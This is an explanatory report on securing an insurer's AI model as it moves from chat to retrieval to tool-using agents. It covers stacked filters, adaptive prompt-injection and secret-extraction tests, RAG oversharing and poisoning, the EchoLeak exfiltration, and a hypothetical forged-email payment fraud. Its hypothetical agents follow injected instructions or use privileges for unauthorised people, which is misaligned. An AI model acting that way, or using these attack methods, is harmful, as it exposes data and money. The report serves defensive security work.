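Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters alone and combined on 560 agent actions that a filter should block. Some of the filters were language models asked to judge each action, and one was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The fixed patterns missed 13.4% alone. Combined with one of those language models, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Using language models from different companies brought no clear improvement.

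Language models fail on the same actions partly because some actions are hard for any of them to judge. The fixed patterns work differently and so fail on different actions. They are also narrow, and missed 53% on a set of actions from a field that the rules did not cover. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the filters, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that avoided all of them.

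An accurate filter can also add nothing to the filters already in place. When Yang added rules for cloud computing to the fixed patterns, the miss rate of the patterns alone fell by a fifth. But the patterns and language models together caught no more actions than before, because the language models already caught the ones the new rules found. A deployer should therefore measure all the filters together and check what the vendor counts as a catch. One language model in the study missed 1.4% of actions if referring a case to a person counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not.

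Adding layers reduces misses but increases false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1% of messages will together wrongly flag up to 2%. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around an old open model. Based on each safeguard's individual results, the combination should have refused 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. The 83% rate may not apply to current products, but the underestimate is a good reason to test a combination before launch.

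A deployer can reverse this trade-off by blocking a message only when both filters flag it. If two of the filters from the million-message example made independent errors, the pair would block about 900 hostile messages and 100 harmless ones, a precision of 90%. But it would miss almost 10% of attacks instead of 5%. Anthropic's two-stage design uses this principle to keep refusals low.

### An attacker who keeps trying

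Error rates per message also understate the danger from a persistent attacker, who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same failed message may achieve nothing, while an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may succeed more often than this calculation implies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers could defeat all 12 published defences in the study, most of them more than 90% of the time.

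*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long nine configurations could protect three secrets, such as an access token, in a system prompt. The attacker, also a language model, sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its next attacks. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

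| Defence | Round in which most or all of the secrets leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Fixed patterns and a classifier that screen messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions to rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of the above defences plus an output check | Never |
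| The same combination without the output check | Never, but fragments of other text leaked |
| Output check alone | Never |

The output check is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000, so the 15,000 may refer to each of the two configurations that included the check.

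Short tests would have missed most of these failures. After 25 rounds, the configuration with security rules at both ends had leaked only small fragments, but 252 rounds later it had leaked nearly everything. A defence that fails on average once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 78% chance of getting through a 250-attempt test without a failure.

The output check and the researchers' scoring both relied on exact text matching, so a reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could get past both. The check's perfect score therefore shows that it reliably stops exact copies, whatever the attacker persuades the model to do, but it doesn't show that no information escaped. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

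Exact matching suits secrets that the deployer knows in advance and that have only one useful form. The insurer can list the bank account and claim numbers that a customer has no right to see, and block any reply that contains one. Descriptions, such as that of the faulty lock in the burglary report, have no fixed wording to match. A classifier might recognise some of them, but with the uncertainty that exact matching avoids, so least privilege protects them better.

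The combination without the output check also did better than the paper's headline suggests. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none leaked a complete secret. Because this was a single run, it is weak evidence that several unreliable defences can together make a good one, but it does suggest that they limit the damage.

### Why filters are still worth having

Few of the insurer's customers will run thousands of attacks. The insurer can expect most abuse to come from customers trying something they saw online, and filters handle familiar attacks well. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that a small filter on tool results reduced successful attacks by 75 to 77 percentage points across three families of models. It took about 39 milliseconds per result on an ordinary processor and raised no false alarms on 110 harmless results. With a sample that small, the actual false alarm rate could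 be as high as 2.7%, but a filter that takes so little compute would still be worth having.

Filters also make attacks take more effort. In the test by Deep and colleagues, the undefended model leaked its secrets in round 9, and the single defences that eventually failed lasted four to thirty times as long. The extra effort matters more if the insurer also limits how many messages an account can send. An attack that needs 390 messages takes a few minutes without a limit, but almost two weeks at 30 messages a day.

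A persistent attacker who sends 20 hostile messages through a filter that catches 95% of them will also raise about 19 alarms from one account. A harmless customer whose messages each have a 1% chance of a false alarm has about one chance in 1,000 of raising three or more in 20 messages. Several alarms from one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm, so the insurer can prioritise those accounts for human review. The reviewer should read the conversation before suspending the account, because a harmless customer can also raise repeated false alarms. Someone who describes an arson attack, or who writes in a language the filter handles badly, may set it off with every message.

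## What changes when the assistant retrieves documents?

At stage A, one filter on the customer's message and another on the reply cover nearly everything that changes between conversations. At stage B, most of the text in the context window may come from people who are not in the chat. The right documents make the model less likely to invent an answer, but it can still repeat false statements or disclose confidential information from them.

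### From a stored file to an answer

The application does most of its work before anyone asks a question. It copies documents from the claim store and the claims mailbox and extracts their text, a step called ingestion. It then splits each document into passages, because a whole claim file is too long to search precisely. For *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) built a typical system of this kind to test filters, splitting English Wikipedia into 27,861,520 passages of at least 1,000 characters each.

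Next, an embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The application does the same to the question, scales all the lists to the same overall size, and compares them by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

With two numbers per list, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) score 0. Real lists are much longer. The embedding model that She and colleagues used produces lists of 768 numbers. Embedding search can match "burst pipe" with "escape of water", the usual term in British policies, even though the phrases share no words. Keyword search, the older method, looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, which makes it better at finding a claim number. Hybrid search combines the two methods.

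When someone asks a question, the application finds the passages with the highest scores, often about five. A permission check should exclude any that the person isn't allowed to read. The application then adds the remaining passages to the context window with the question, and the model writes its answer.

| Failure | Where it enters | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Oversharing | At the permission check, or at ingestion if the copy loses the original's access rights | The index or service account can read more than the user may, and the answer discloses it |
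| Poisoning | At ingestion, as a planted or altered document | The search selects the document, and the answer becomes false |
| Indirect prompt injection | At ingestion, taking effect once the text is in the window | The document carries instructions, and the model follows them |

A document can poison an answer without containing any instructions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted page resembling the question may push the legitimate evidence out of the top results. A detector that looks only for instructions would miss such a page.

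### When the search can read more than the user may

An application usually uses a service account to search documents, an identity that belongs to the software rather than a person. That account needs access to every document any user might ask about. If the application doesn't check who is asking, each user in effect gets the account's access.

The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a collection of cases from the security company Intrinsec, describes a research finding by Unit 42, a group at Palo Alto Networks. An agent built on Google's Vertex AI had a service account with excessive default permissions, and anyone who took over that account could reach data elsewhere in the customer's cloud project. The research assumed the attacker had already compromised the account, so it shows how far the damage could spread but not how often this happens.

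The user's own permissions may also be too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's e-mail, files and chats, searches with the permissions of the person who asks. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* nevertheless ranks oversharing as the largest data security risk in a Copilot rollout. Its example is a site of sensitive personnel documents that someone has shared with the entire staff. The mistake may go unnoticed while employees have to browse to the site, but Copilot can bring up the contents as soon as one of them asks a related question.

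Measurements of oversharing come mostly from companies that sell remedies for it. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in the US, Canada and Europe. *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 29% said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data that they should not have accessed, and 93% were confident that their governance could support responsible use of AI. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 22% reported such an exposure and were still confident. The survey includes only exposures that leaders noticed and were willing to report.

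Concentric AI, a data security company, found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The figure comes from the company's own customers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization*. It doesn't measure harm, and many of those records may have gone to people who were entitled to see them.

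A better-documented failure shows that a software error can defeat a correctly written rule. Microsoft lets organisations label e-mails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat from processing them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, 2026, and Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3. According to Intrinsec, Microsoft said users gained no access beyond their existing permissions, so this was not oversharing in the strict sense. The insurer could check for such failures by keeping a dummy confidential file in its index and regularly asking the assistant about it.

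### When a document changes the answer

A poisoning attack has to succeed twice. The search has to select the planted document, and the document then has to change what the model writes:

P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer, given retrieved)

Published success rates are hard to compare because some measure the product of all the factors and others measure only the first factor. The rates also depend heavily on what the attacker knows and can do in each test.

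The best-known result comes from PoisonedRAG, which *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes as the first attack of this kind. It succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts per targeted question. The attacker needed to be able to add documents and to know the question in advance. Five such texts could fill every slot in an application that inserts the top five passages into the prompt.

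Some tests also leave out most of the legitimate documents that would compete with the planted one. The main experiment in *ToxicRAG* (2026) used 100 questions from a collection of 2,681,468 documents but indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages. The full collection would have given the search over 20,000 times as many legitimate passages to choose from. A separate experiment in the paper added background documents, so it is a better guide to large collections.

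Ordinary engineering can also hinder an attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks became much less effective once the application split documents into passages and used a second model to rerank the search results. An attack the researchers designed for such systems did substantially better than the older ones.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, reports a similar pattern for hybrid search, based on 50 attempts to poison a collection of 67,941 documents from a security forum. Each attack used two planted documents that had to be retrieved together. Software tuned their text to the embedding model, which normally requires access to that model or a close copy. Embedding search retrieved both documents in 38% of attempts, and hybrid search in none. When Thornton tuned the documents against both kinds of search, 20% to 44% of attempts succeeded. These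 figures cover retrieval only. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate of the first attack against hybrid search could still be about 6%.

*DisarmRAG* (2025) argues that planted documents alone are not enough to mislead a system. Its attack assumes that the victim has installed a search model altered by the attacker, which is an unusual degree of access. Intrinsec's collection contains two research cases of knowledge-base poisoning and no real incidents. Intrinsec selected notable public reports, so this is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, but there is no public sign that it is common.

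Some assumptions that are unrealistic for a large public collection are realistic for a claim file, so this should not reassure the insurer much. A claimant can add documents by e-mailing them. They can also guess what the handler will ask, since every handler wants to know whether the loss is covered and whether the price is fair. A single claim may also contain no more passages than the small index in *ToxicRAG*.

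Guidance for handlers needs stricter protection because one false rule can affect every claim. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense* tested a knowledge base of 60 policy rules and, without knowing the questions in advance, created false rules that ranked highly for all types of question. The insurer should keep its guidance in a separate index that only a few named staff can change, and never add incoming mail to it.

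### When a document carries instructions

An instruction hidden in a document has no effect until the system retrieves it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats retrieval as the attacker's main obstacle and found that a single optimised text, once retrieved, could consistently control the system's behaviour. In a claim file this obstacle largely disappears, because an application that looks up documents by claim number will fetch whatever the claimant sent.

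A filter on the user's message doesn't check for instructions in retrieved documents. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and that it can arrive through a legitimate channel such as a support ticket. The insurer therefore has to screen documents as well as messages.

Intrinsec lists five cases of indirect injection, three from research and two real incidents. In one incident, 31 companies used prefilled links to make assistants favour them in later recommendations. In the other, malware contained false error messages intended to mislead an analyst's AI tool. Neither incident involved stealing company data through retrieved documents. The evidence for that kind of theft comes mainly from researchers who attack commercial products with the makers' knowledge, and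 EchoLeak is the most thoroughly documented example.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could obtain an organisation's internal data by sending one e-mail to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee did not have to click anything. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the e-mail.

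*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' account of an attack that could expose anything in Copilot's context window. This included the chat history, names of people and organisations loaded in advance, and material Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attack could not directly reach files that the employee could not access, but a senior manager may have access to much of the company's data.

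Several kinds of defence failed in turn. A classifier designed to catch injected instructions let the e-mail through. An output filter for external links left open the route by which the data would leave. A browser rule that restricts which sites a page may contact did not stop the transfer. Copilot also did not list the e-mail among its sources, so the employee had no reason to suspect it.

Ravia argues that the underlying fault was a "scope violation", in which text from someone outside the organisation made the model use internal data that the outsider had no right to see. Copilot had put the outsider's e-mail and the internal documents in the same context window. The permission check had worked, because the employee was entitled to read both.

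Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first reported repairs to April 2025 and the completed fix to May. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on June 11, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

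Nobody has reported an attack on a real customer. Microsoft said attackers had not exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists exploitation as "none" in its assessment in the public GCVE record (2025). Microsoft runs the service and was best placed to know, so the other two statements add little independent evidence. Customers may be unable to check for themselves. In a related flaw in ChatGPT's research tool, the data left from the provider's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the customer's own monitoring could miss it.

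Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI application. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be accurate, since EchoLeak was new in needing no click and reaching so much data. In 2026 Microsoft published and fixed another flaw, *CVE 2026 42824*, which also let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. Fixing each route for leaking data is necessary, but others remain as long as outside text and confidential data share a context window and the assistant has some way to send data out.

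### When harmless documents change a filter's verdict

Retrieved text can also weaken a filter without anyone attacking it. "RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?" tested three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were instructed to act as filters. The test used 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets, each paired with five Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. Every filter judged each question with and without the passages. The passages were harmless and the question stayed the same, so a reliable filter should have given the same verdict both times.

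To test output filters, the researchers generated 54,179 replies with eight language models. Each filter judged each reply twice, once with only the original question and once with the question and its retrieved passages.

| | Input filters | Output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five filters | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 that the researchers checked by hand |

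Llama Guard 4 had the least stable input verdicts. It changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse. The share of harmful questions it missed therefore rose by about

24 × (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 19 percentage points

It was the most stable of the three Llama Guards when used as an output filter. A deployer therefore has to test a filter separately for each use.

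Adding a single passage changed many verdicts, and adding up to nine more had only a modest further effect, so longer text does not seem to be the main cause of the changes. Relevance mattered somewhat but not consistently, as randomly chosen passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for three of the input filters and more for the other two.

When retrieved passages were added to 1,569 harmless questions that sound harmful, input filters changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages appeared to push verdicts towards "safe", which corrects false alarms but also hides real threats. The researchers suggest two explanations. The filters may have learned to associate informative, encyclopaedic text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a longer input makes them less certain. The experiment doesn't settle which is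 right. In either case, the filter processes the question and passages together, so the passages can affect its verdict even though it is supposed to judge only the question.

Two simple remedies did little. When the larger gpt-oss model reasoned for longer, the share of verdicts that changed fell by about 0.5 percentage points for input and 1.5 for output. The smaller one often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

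The study tested five filters on one collection of documents, and its Wikipedia articles differ from the insurer's repair invoices, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for the insurer. The comparison verdicts came from filters run without the retrieved passages, which suggests that the insurer can send the customer's question to the input filter before adding any documents, and screen each document with a separate detector. The check that compares a reply with its sources still needs both as input.

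### Filtering by the user's own permissions

The most dependable way to prevent oversharing is to give the model only documents the user is allowed to read. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend this in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. The application should use the company's existing access rules to limit the search to what the user is permitted to see, and filter the results before the model receives them.

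In symbols, if D is the set of indexed passages and u the user, the application should insert

the k best matches in {d ∈ D : u may read d}

The answer can depend on whether the application checks permissions before or after it searches. Suppose a customer asks about a burst pipe and the application first takes the five best matches from all 40,000 claims. All five may belong to other people. If the permission check then removes them, the customer gets an answer based on no documents, even though their own file contains the relevant report. If the application applies permissions first, it retrieves the five best passages from that file.

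The model can't disclose a document it never received, no matter how an attacker prompts it. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at Concentric AI, argues this in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*. His company sells tools for controlling access to data, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

Permission filtering has two main gaps. First, it copies any mistake in the original permissions, so a personnel file shared with all staff by mistake remains open to all staff. The insurer should look for such files before it connects the assistant, and make sure that access changes in the claim store reach the index promptly. Second, it does not stop hostile text that the user is allowed to read, as in EchoLeak. A claims handler has to read what claimants send, so a filter based on her permissions will always let that material through, including any hostile text.

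### A repair quote at stage B

A customer with a flooded kitchen e-mails the insurer a repair quote for £3,400. The loss adjuster had estimated the work at £2,100. The application adds the quote to the claim file, records that it came from the customer, splits it into passages and indexes them. The next day a claims handler asks the assistant whether the quoted price is reasonable.

If the search covered the whole index, the closest matches might be quotes for other customers' kitchens, including names and addresses. Filtering by the handler's permissions may not help, because handlers often cover for colleagues, so she may be allowed to open all 40,000 claims. The application should also restrict the search to the claim she is working on. If each claim has about 60 passages, this reduces the searchable text from 2.4 million passages to 60. She can still compare prices using a separate table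 of repair costs without personal details.

Suppose the quote falsely states that the adjuster agreed to the higher price by telephone. This poisoned quote contains no instruction for an injection detector to find, and the handler is entitled to read it. The assistant might report that the price is reasonable because the adjuster approved it. A check against the retrieved documents would pass this answer because the quote supports it. A claimant could tell the same lie in a letter, but the handler would see who wrote it, whereas a summary can easily omit the source. The application should therefore show who supplied each statement and display the adjuster's figure directly from the adjuster's record.

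The quote could instead contain an instruction, unnoticed by the handler, that makes the model leave the adjuster's estimate out of its answer. Permission filtering doesn't stop this either. If the handler relies on the answer, the insurer overpays by £1,300. Displaying the adjuster's figure outside the model's reply helps here as well, because nothing in the quote can remove it.

An attacker could use the same instruction to try to expose the adjuster's private notes, which may record a suspicion of fraud. The stage B assistant cannot send e-mail, and its chat window should show only plain text, so the notes cannot leak automatically. The handler could still paste an answer containing them into a message to the claimant without noticing. If the claimant asks about the quote in the customer chat, the application applies the claimant's permissions and never retrieves the notes, so the assistant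 has nothing confidential to reveal.

The handler's session is more dangerous because it combines the claimant's text with the insurer's confidential notes. The insurer can separate them by giving the model only the quote and asking it for the total price. Ordinary software then compares that number with the adjuster's estimate. A hostile quote could still make the model return the wrong total, but the handler can check the total against the last line of the quote.

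## What changes when the assistant can act through tools?

At stage B, a hostile quote could distort what the assistant told a claims handler, but she could still notice the problem before any payment was made. At stage C, the assistant updates the claim, writes to the repairer and makes the payment itself, so text that misleads the model can cause a loss before anyone reads an answer.

### The tool-call loop

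The insurer's application gives the model the handler's request and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and the fields the tool needs, such as a claim number and an amount. The model then calls tools and reads the results until it writes a reply instead of a call, or until it reaches the application's step limit.

The order of an agent's tool calls is not fixed in advance. Each result becomes part of the input for the next call, so an e-mail the agent opens at its second step can influence a payment it makes at its fifth.

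### Three ordinary calls

Suppose a plumber has repaired a flooded kitchen and the insurer owes him £480. Someone else writes to the claims mailbox in his name and includes an injected instruction. A handler asks the agent to deal with new mail on the claim and pay whatever is due. The agent reads the message and then makes three tool calls.

| Call | What a check of this call alone finds | What makes it harmful |
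|---|---|---|
| Change the plumber's bank details on the claim | A real claim and a valid account number; staff make such changes every week | The new details come from a stranger |
| E-mail the sender to confirm the change | A polite and accurate message | The thief learns that the change worked, and the plumber hears nothing |
| Pay the plumber £480 | An amount under the limit that matches an unpaid invoice | The account changed a minute earlier |

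A filter for harmful text would pass all three calls, and a stricter threshold would not help. When the plumber really does change banks, the agent makes the same three calls in much the same words. If the calls are identical in the honest and fraudulent cases, a filter that reads only the calls gives both cases the same score, so it must either pass the fraud or block the honest plumber. The two cases differ in who asked for the change, and the calls do not contain that information.

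The insurer could let the filter read the whole conversation, including the e-mail. That helps only if the application has recorded where each passage came from. It also puts the attacker's text into the filter's input, and in tests by She and colleagues, adding even harmless passages to a filter's input changed its verdicts.

The harm also depends on the two actions together. The payment alone would have reached the real plumber, and changing the account number would have lost no money until somebody paid into the new account.

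### Whose authority the agent uses

The stranger cannot log in to the claims system but can act on it through the agent, because the system checks only that the agent has permission. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with less privilege gets to act on their behalf. In conventional software, a developer can usually fix the problem, for example by passing along the identity of the person behind each request so that the database can check that person's rights. David C argues that the problem cannot be fixed completely in a language model, because the model has no dependable way to tell whose authority is behind each part of the text in its context window.

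An agent can use its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access, even without any hidden text. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has write access to file systems across a company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and, in the same message, to clear the firewall's logs. It does both. The employee asked openly, so an injection detector would have nothing to find. The system lacked a check on whether this employee may delete logs.

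The damage a confused deputy can do depends on excessive agency, the third entry on OWASP's 2026 list, which covers excess functions, permissions and autonomy. At stage C, an e-mail tool that can also delete messages would have excess functions. A payment tool that works on every claim, when the handler has only one open, would have excess permissions. An agent that can change bank details without anyone's confirmation would have excess autonomy. These excesses also make an unprompted mistake worse, as with the gym-booking agent.

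In the plumber's case, the insurer could remove the agent's ability to change bank details. The forged e-mail might still mislead the model, but the £480 would go to the plumber.

### A three-part test for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies agents that can leak data by a combination of three features: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak had all three. The insurer's stage B assistant has the first two, and its plain-text chat window is meant to prevent the third, but the e-mail tool at stage C provides it.

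Other channels are easier to overlook. A payment reference can carry a few characters to whoever receives the money. A web address the agent opens can carry much more, and so can a note on a record that an outside repairer can read. The insurer has to check what an outsider could learn through each tool.

Willison's test concerns data theft, so an agent can pass it and still lose money. Removing the e-mail tool would close the outward channel, but the thief would still have received the £480, because the fraud did not require private information to leave the insurer. An outsider's text in the context window and a tool that can change something valuable are enough for that kind of loss.

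### What each new connection adds

Many agents use tools that other companies run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to these tools. A supplier runs a server that lists its tools in a fixed format, and any compatible application can fetch the list, show it to a model and send the model's calls to the server. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate connection for each pairing of application and tool.

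Suppliers write part of the context window when they describe their tools. A tool's description can be included in every request, even when the tool isn't used, so a hostile description can reach the model without being retrieved by a search. The supplier can also change a description after the insurer has reviewed it. MCP standardises the format of the tool list but does not guarantee that the supplier is honest.

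A tool's description can distort an agent's choices even if it contains no instructions. According to ASD's ACSC, agents select tools unreliably when descriptions are poor or misleading, and they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The ACSC also warns of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool or agent under a name close to a legitimate one. Because some tools load new software packages while running, another risk the ACSC raises, a review before launch cannot cover all the code they run.

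Stored memory lets an injection outlast the conversation where it happened. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a hostile e-mail could lead it to record that one repairer's invoices need no checking. The application would then load that note into later sessions as the insurer's own material. By then someone may have deleted the e-mail, and screening new mail will not detect the note.

Agents use credentials, which are secret keys or tokens, to identify themselves to other software. Attackers can steal credentials more easily when an organisation never changes them, protects them poorly or shares them among several agents. If the insurer's claims agent and renewals agent used the same key, the payment system could not distinguish their payments, and cancelling the key would stop both agents.

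Permissions checked only at start-up become outdated as people change jobs. If a claims handler moves to another team at noon, an agent that read her permissions at nine can keep opening her old claims until someone restarts it.

When agents pass work to one another, they can also pass on errors. ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical example in which several faults combine. A small fault makes a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand over vague subtasks until they strain the system's resources. Parts of the system fail, and one agent fills the gap with invented output that others treat as fact. In this degraded state, an agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions to the other agents and gives access to sensitive documents.

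The agencies' hypothetical procurement scenario combines several of these weaknesses. To avoid friction, the organisation gives its agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents rely on the procurement agent's output. As a result, an attacker who compromises one minor tool can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

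A review that graded each tool by its own function would have ranked this one near the bottom. Its importance came from the agent it was connected to. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but a busy organisation could easily make each of the decisions that allowed it.

### How often injected instructions succeed

Whether the forged e-mail works depends heavily on the model. Developers train models to prioritise the deployer's instructions over instructions found in data, and there is good evidence that newer models are much better at resisting such instructions.

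Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. One test is a benchmark of indirect injections that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several model developers. It uses 1,130 attacks from competitions, selected because they worked on more than one model, in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. Separate tests of coding and screen control use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. A browser test uses attacks by professional testers in 129 environments.

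| Test | Attempts allowed | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, chance of a success | 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Benchmark, chance of a success | 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, share of attempts that succeed | 200 per scenario | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Screen control, share of attempts that succeed | 200 per scenario | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Browser, share of attempts that succeed | 10 per scenario | 31.5% | 3.70% |

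These rates are for models that reason before they answer, without extra safeguards. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate of successful attempts fell by a factor of about 13 in coding and screen control, and by more than 8 in the browser. In the coding test, changing the model lowered the rate more than adding a filter did. Probes that inspect tool results cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, while the rate for Opus 5 without probes was 0.56%.

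Older results point the same way, although they come from different tests and cannot be compared exactly. In November 2025, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers who went through a computer's screen broke Opus 4.6 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test.

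Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports the lowest attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark. By then, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. In tool use, the part of the benchmark closest to the insurer's agent, the rate was 0.0% even with fifteen attempts. Anthropic's breakdown of these runs contains five successes in 7,124.

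The adaptive tests also give the attacker advantages that are rare in practice. Real attackers seldom know the exact set-up, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. Choosing a resistant model may therefore reduce an insurer's risk more than any filter it could buy. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim in its title.

That claim is too strong. The same article notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Resistance also differs widely between developers. In the July comparison, the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts. GPT-5.6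 Sol was at 20.0%, hardly better than GPT-5.5 at 20.8%. On the enlarged benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 9.2%, and most other rivals were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic published these comparisons, and the companies' public services may have included extra safeguards.

A fixed set of attacks can also flatter a model. Anthropic warns of this, and its own September results are a good illustration. They include the adaptive coding test, again with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios:

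| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05% | 18 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 0.39% | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the three here, although it did best on the fixed attacks. The rate for Opus 5 was almost five times its July figure. An error that Gray Swan corrected in its earlier runs does not explain the increase, because it affected only runs labelled as without reasoning.

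A safeguard against a different danger may be part of the explanation. In the September tests, if a classifier flagged a request as a possible cyber or biology risk, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead of the newer model. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the benchmark went to Opus 4.8, which was the weakest model in July's coding test. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic does not list as having this fallback on the benchmark, scored almost the same in both months.

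The fallback cannot fully explain the 9.26% rate. Even if Opus 4.8 had answered every request, its July rate would give only about 7%, so the attacker or the set-up probably changed as well. Anthropic found that fallback did no harm on the fixed attacks, but those attacks succeeded too rarely to show what happens with an adaptive attacker. Household claims should seldom trigger a cyber or biology classifier, but a deployer should still log which model answered each request, since it may have tested a different one.

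Averages also conceal large differences between tasks. If each attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 2.68% chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would break any given scenario

1 − 0.9732²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.6%

of the time, so on average fewer than one of the 40 would hold out. In fact 13 did. Some tasks are evidently much easier to subvert than others, and the insurer can find out which kind it has only by testing its own agent with its own tools.

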